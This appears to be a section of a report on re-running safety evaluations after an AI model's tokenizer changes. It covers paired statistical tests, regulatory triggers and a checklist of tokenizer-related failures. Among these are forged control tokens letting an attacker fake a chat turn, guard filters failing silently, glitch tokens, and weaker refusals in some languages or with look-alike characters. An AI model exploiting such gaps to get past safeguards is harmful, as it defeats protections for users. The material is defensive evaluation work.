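The 500 prompts at the start of this section gave 17 unsafe answers with the old version and 25 with the new one. Such a small difference could easily be chance. Because both versions received the same prompts, the evaluator can check how each prompt's result changed:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 473 | 10 |
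| Old version unsafe | 2 | 15 |

Ten prompts went from safe to unsafe and two went the other way. The net rise is eight prompts, or 1.6 percentage points.

The 488 prompts with the same result for both versions say nothing about which is safer, so the exact McNemar test uses only the 12 that changed. If the versions were equally safe, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. Twelve tosses have 4,096 possible outcomes. In 79 of them, two or fewer tosses come up heads (1 + 12 + 66), and in another 79, two or fewer come up tails. The probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to two is therefore

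*p* = (79 + 79) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.04

This is moderate evidence that the new version is less safe on prompts like these. The evidence would be much weaker if the evaluator had given each version its own 500 prompts, because the same totals of 17 and 25 would then give a *p*-value of about 0.2.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the ten prompts that became unsafe are all rewordings of one request, the evaluator has found only one change. An evaluator who runs 20 significance tests should also expect about one *p*-value below 0.05 even if nothing has changed.

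Automated judges make mistakes, and an old judge may misclassify refusals that a new version phrases differently, so someone should read the 12 pairs of replies whose results changed. If three of the ten new failures turned out to be refusals, the split would be seven to two, with a *p*-value of 0.18. Models often answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so running the old version twice helps show how many results change without a new version.

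A *p*-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two versions are equally safe. If five prompts became unsafe and none became safe, the rate would rise by one percentage point, but the *p*-value would be 0.06.

A model that passes every prompt in a safety test may still give some unsafe answers. If its true rate of unsafe answers is *r*, the probability of no failures in 500 independent prompts is (1 − *r*)^500. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.6%, so after 500 prompts without a failure, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 6,000 unsafe answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

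Two versions can therefore both get a perfect score and still have different true failure rates. A version with a true rate of 0.3% has a 22% chance of passing all 500 prompts. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and people trying to get harmful answers will look for other kinds.

### Finding out whether the tokenizer caused it

The paired test compares two whole versions, which usually differ in much more than their tokenizers. Adding prompts would make the evaluator more certain that the versions differ, but it would not help explain why.

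To identify the cause, a developer would have to vary the tokenizer and the training separately. That means training four models, one for each combination. The figures here are invented percentages of unsafe answers:

| | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| New training | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The models that scored 3.4% and 5.0% correspond to the released versions. The other two show that nearly all of the rise comes from the training, because changing only the tokenizer adds 0.2 points in either row. If the model with the new tokenizer and the old training had scored 4.8%, the tokenizer would probably be the main cause. If the new tokenizer did harm only in combination with the new training, both intermediate models would have scored close to 3.4%.

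One model per combination wouldn't be enough, because results also vary between repeat training runs. Suppose three runs with the old tokenizer gave rates of 3.0%, 3.5% and 4.1%, and three with the new one gave 3.3%, 3.9% and 4.4%. A McNemar test comparing the 3.0% run with the 4.4% run might well find a significant difference, but the two groups overlap too much to attribute it to the tokenizer.

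Only a developer could do this with a leading model, and even a developer probably wouldn't pay for a dozen full training runs to answer one question. It would be affordable with small models. A tokenizer transplant would cost even less, but the developer would need to use a control like that of Yamaguchi and colleagues and also test refusals.

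## When should safety evaluations be run again after a tokenizer change?

A developer can decide to retest a model without knowing whether a new tokenizer changed its behaviour. The developer only has to judge whether the old results might now be wrong and whether finding out is worth the effort. This decision is usually easy for a major release, because the developer tests the new version anyway, but it is harder when only part of the system changes.

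### What Anthropic did with Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with a new system card, a detailed account of the model's tests. The card has 232 pages, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, and Anthropic released the model under the same internal safety standard as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic described Opus 4.7's overall safety profile as similar to that of Opus 4.6, with low rates of deception, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. In an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, Opus 4.7 did modestly better than Opus 4.6, though not as well as Mythos Preview. It improved on honesty and resistance to prompt injection but did modestly worse on advice about controlled substances. The tokenizer could conceivably have contributed to that decline, since drug names are rare words that a new vocabulary might split differently, but a change in training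 is a simpler explanation.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 mentions the tokenizer only in its advice on moving from Opus 4.6, mainly because of the effect on token use, and not in the part on safety. The system card has chapters on cyber security, election integrity and prompt injection, among others, according to the contents page of an unofficial Chinese translation, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026). The chapter titles don't rule out a test of the tokenizer, but the results in the announcement compare whole models, so they don't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

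All Things How reports that Opus 4.7 got worse at retrieving several facts from a long text. The new tokenizer might be part of the cause, because the same text now takes more tokens and the model has to search a longer sequence. But the training changed too, so comparing the two versions can't separate the causes.

Anthropic also ran safety tests on Claude Sonnet 5, the first Sonnet model with the new tokenizer. Opus 4.8 has the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7, but Anthropic still tested it on harmful requests, mental health, child safety and bias, and found that it generally did as well as Opus 4.7 or better. Anthropic also measured Opus 4.8's hacking ability with and without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes another set of tests before release. Anthropic appears to test again when it releases a new model, whether or not the tokenizer has changed.

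### What the rules require

The EU's voluntary code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier models", which both laws define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic also has its own safety policy.

The table shows when each of these calls for a new assessment or report. Its sources are the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1.

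| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A new model, or a material change in a model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools, among other grounds | Carry out a full risk assessment |
| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Publish a transparency report |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Publish a transparency report |
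| Anthropic's policy in August 2025 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | Run comprehensive evaluations |

None of these triggers names the tokenizer.

The EU code gives further training, new tools and more computing power at run time as examples of what might materially change a model. A new tokenizer would also count if it had a large enough effect. Signatories must also act when something materially undermines the external validity of their evaluations, meaning how well the results predict behaviour outside the test. If a developer deliberately makes a change that triggers a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before releasing the change, but it needn't repeat parts of the old one that are still appropriate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says more simply that the process applies before a new release or "a significant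 update".

Developers must reassess a model when they have reason to think its behaviour has changed materially, but they may have no such reason until they test it. The code partly solves this by requiring lighter tests at trigger points that each developer sets, for instance by time or training compute. If those tests show a problem, the developer must assess the model more thoroughly.

The code also exempts developers from using outside evaluators for a model they can treat as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. If a new tokenizer made a token limit too tight and so lowered the new model's score, the developer might wrongly conclude that the model qualifies. The code requires evaluators to avoid underestimating a model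 and to adapt the amount of computing they allow, so leaving the limit unadjusted would arguably break its rules.

SB 53 gives the developer more discretion. Companies with annual revenue above \$500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report. They must also publish a framework that includes their criteria for deciding whether a modification is substantial. New York has the same requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A tokenizer change to an existing model therefore requires a report if it is a substantial modification under the developer's own criteria, reasonably applied.

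Similarly, Anthropic says in its proposals for a transparency law that developers should update their system cards if they substantially modify a model.

The Californian law also covers only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could comply without reporting that a new version gives worse advice on drugs or refuses less often in Tamil.

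### Triggers based on compute or capability

Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 voluntarily, since the model met neither of the conditions in the company's 2025 policy. Those conditions would also miss most tokenizer transplants. Further training made Yamaguchi and colleagues' Llama model much worse at following exact instructions, but it used only about a thirty-thousandth as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3. A threshold of four times the compute would therefore have missed the damage.

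Anthropic has also tied commitments to capability. The Opus 4.6 system card mentions one that covers "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Such a trigger makes sense for dangerous abilities, but a version that is no more capable than the last can still refuse less.

### When does a changed model count as a new one?

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, so regulators need to know when a modified model counts as a new one. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests basing the answer at least partly on how much the model's behaviour has changed. Regulators could measure this change directly or estimate it from proxies such as the amount of fine-tuning.

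For direct measurement, they prefer to compare the two models' levels of ability in several broad areas:

distance = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + …

where *a*₁ is the original model's level in the first area and *b*₁ is the altered model's. If one level rises by 0.2 and another falls by 0.1, the distance is 0.3. Two models with equal abilities have a distance of zero, even if one of them refuses far fewer harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave a measure of tendencies for later work.

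Their other option compares the models' answers to individual questions and corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

This similarity measure was proposed for multiple-choice tests, but the same arithmetic works for refusals. In the previous section's invented example, the two versions had the same result on 488 of 500 prompts, an agreement of 97.6%. Because both versions were nearly always safe, two unrelated models with the same failure rates would agree on 91.9% of prompts. The similarity is (0.976 − 0.919) ÷ (1 − 0.919), or about 0.70, which is much less reassuring than 97.6%. For a tokenizer change, this kind of measure is probably more useful than a comparison of average failure rates, because it also detects changes that cancel out in an average.

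Neither measure has a threshold, and Pacchiardi and colleagues regard setting one as a policy matter. They list fine-tuning a model, removing knowledge from it and storing its weights less precisely as changes that affect its behaviour. The list doesn't include changing the tokenizer, but they say it is incomplete.

### Is a new tokenizer a reason to test again?

The argument for repeating every safety test is that nobody can predict where a new tokenizer will cause problems. Lopardo and colleagues found no measure of a tokenizer that reliably predicts them, even on ordinary benchmarks. Selected tests can find only the kinds of failure that someone thought of, whereas a broad evaluation may also reveal others. The EU code requires open-ended testing for this reason. The main objection is the delay, because the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is a long time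 for a small update.

Others could reasonably reply that a rule about tokenizers would be redundant, because a new vocabulary in a leading model nearly always comes with new training, which is reason enough to test again. Controlled experiments have also found mostly small differences between reasonable tokenizers, often no larger than those between repeat training runs. If developers already test every major release, as Anthropic does, the rule would only add paperwork.

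That reply is convincing about whether to test, but it leaves open what to test. A developer could repeat its usual evaluation in full and still miss the problems that a new tokenizer is most likely to cause. An evaluation in English won't detect weaker refusals in Bengali, and an evaluation of the model alone won't detect that a filter has stopped working. A new tokenizer is therefore a good reason to add checks for these problems to the usual evaluation, even if it shouldn't trigger an evaluation by itself.

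Running only the specific checks makes sense when the rest of the system is unchanged, which is rare for a new model but common for updates to the software around a model.

### Changes to part of the system

Safety evaluations should be run again in full after a tokenizer transplant, because the transplant changes the model's weights as well as its input. If they find a problem, testing a control copy trained without the new vocabulary would show whether to fix the vocabulary or the training.

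Adding control tokens, as the developers of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 appear to have done, is a smaller change. Both are new models that need a full evaluation anyway. But if a developer added a token for tool results to an existing model and trained the model just enough to learn it, prompt injection and tool use tests would be the most worth repeating, because how well a model distinguishes a real turn from a forged one depends on what it has learned about such tokens. Tests of refusals of simple one-turn requests need only a smaller sample, to check that the training did no wider damage.

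Changing the chat template can affect behaviour even if the weights and vocabulary stay the same, as the template errors in Wolf and colleagues' early experiment showed. Because the template surrounds every request, a developer who changes it should repeat the main refusal tests and the prompt injection tests. The developer doesn't need to scan the vocabulary for glitch tokens again, since neither the tokens nor their vectors have changed.

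An update to the tokenizer software alone is the easiest case to check. A new version of the library might fix an error in how it normalizes accents or change how it treats control strings in a user's message. The developer can encode many texts with the old and new versions and compare the token IDs without running the model. If the IDs are identical, the model receives the same input, so the update can't change how it responds to those texts. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise say that a different method of computation can't change a model's behaviour if the results are identical.

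If 100,000 randomly chosen messages show no difference between the two tokenizer versions, the true share of affected messages is probably below 0.003%. Attackers don't send random messages, so the test set should also include control strings, invisible characters and text in many scripts. The developer should also convert tokens back into text with both versions, because filters and guard classifiers process that text.

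If some texts produce different token IDs after the update, the developer can use the differences to decide which tests to repeat. If the update affects only full-width letters, the developer should run new tests with full-width letters. If it changes how common English words are split, most requests will be tokenized differently, and the developer should either reverse the update or run the full evaluation.

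Rules for rerunning evaluations that are based on compute or fine-tuning would miss a software update that changes how text is split into tokens, because the update involves no training. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a chatbot's stored notes about a user don't modify the model, because they only change its input. By the same reasoning, the software update wouldn't modify the model, even though it could affect the model's behaviour.

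Companies that host open-weight models often choose the tokenizer software and the chat template themselves, but they may have no legal duty to report changes to them. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a company that only hosts or builds on other developers' models isn't a frontier developer under the RAISE Act.

Outsiders may not notice an update, because the model's name stays the same. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) said that some early bugs in Opus 4.7 had been fixed and suggested that anyone who had problems in the first day or two try again. Evaluators should therefore record the date of each test and, for open models, the versions of the tokenizer software and the template.

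### A proposed list of checks

No law or standard identified here prescribes a set of tests for a new tokenizer. The following list is a proposal based on the failures described in earlier sections. It starts with the checks that need the least compute.

1. **Control tokens.** Encode each control string as part of a user's message and as part of a tool result, and confirm that no reserved token IDs appear. Many tokenizers allow ordinary text to produce control tokens, which lets an attacker forge a turn. Then check that the chat template produces the right IDs.
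2. **Token budgets.** Count the tokens in transcripts of earlier tests with both tokenizers, and adjust every token limit by the ratio. An unadjusted limit can make the new version look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.
3. **Guards and filters.** Send each one a set of harmless, harmful and encoded prompts with known verdicts, and recalculate any threshold that depends on token counts. These safeguards can fail without an error message, even if the model itself is as safe as before.
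4. **Glitch tokens.** Scan the whole new vocabulary for tokens that the model can't repeat. A list made for the old vocabulary is little help, because the new one can contain different poorly trained tokens.
5. **Refusals by language.** Send matching harmful and harmless requests in several languages, including some with little training text and some that don't use the Latin alphabet. A new tokenizer can affect one language a great deal and another hardly at all.
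6. **Altered characters.** Repeat some of the requests with typing errors, look-alike letters, styled letters and invisible characters. A change in normalization can alter what the model reads, and safety training may not cover the new form.

In the last two checks, the judge should count misunderstood requests separately from refusals, because otherwise a model that can't understand a request will seem safe.

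Developers can run all six checks. Outsiders testing a closed model such as Opus 4.7 can compare refusals across languages and spellings, and can count tokens if the company offers a counting service, but they can't scan the model's vocabulary for glitch tokens.

The list leaves out adversarial retokenization because most users can't choose how a provider's software splits their text. A company that accepts token IDs from its customers should add it.

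A failed check doesn't always require a full evaluation. If a filter has an outdated threshold, the developer can correct the threshold and repeat that check. But if the model refuses noticeably less in one language and nobody can find a fault in the template or the test, the developer should run the full evaluation, because the problem may well extend to requests outside the sample.

Developers could adopt these checks without waiting for new rules. A signatory of the EU code could list tokenizer changes among its trigger points for lighter tests. A company covered by SB 53 could state in its framework that replacing an existing model's vocabulary counts as a substantial modification, while a software update that leaves every token ID unchanged does not.
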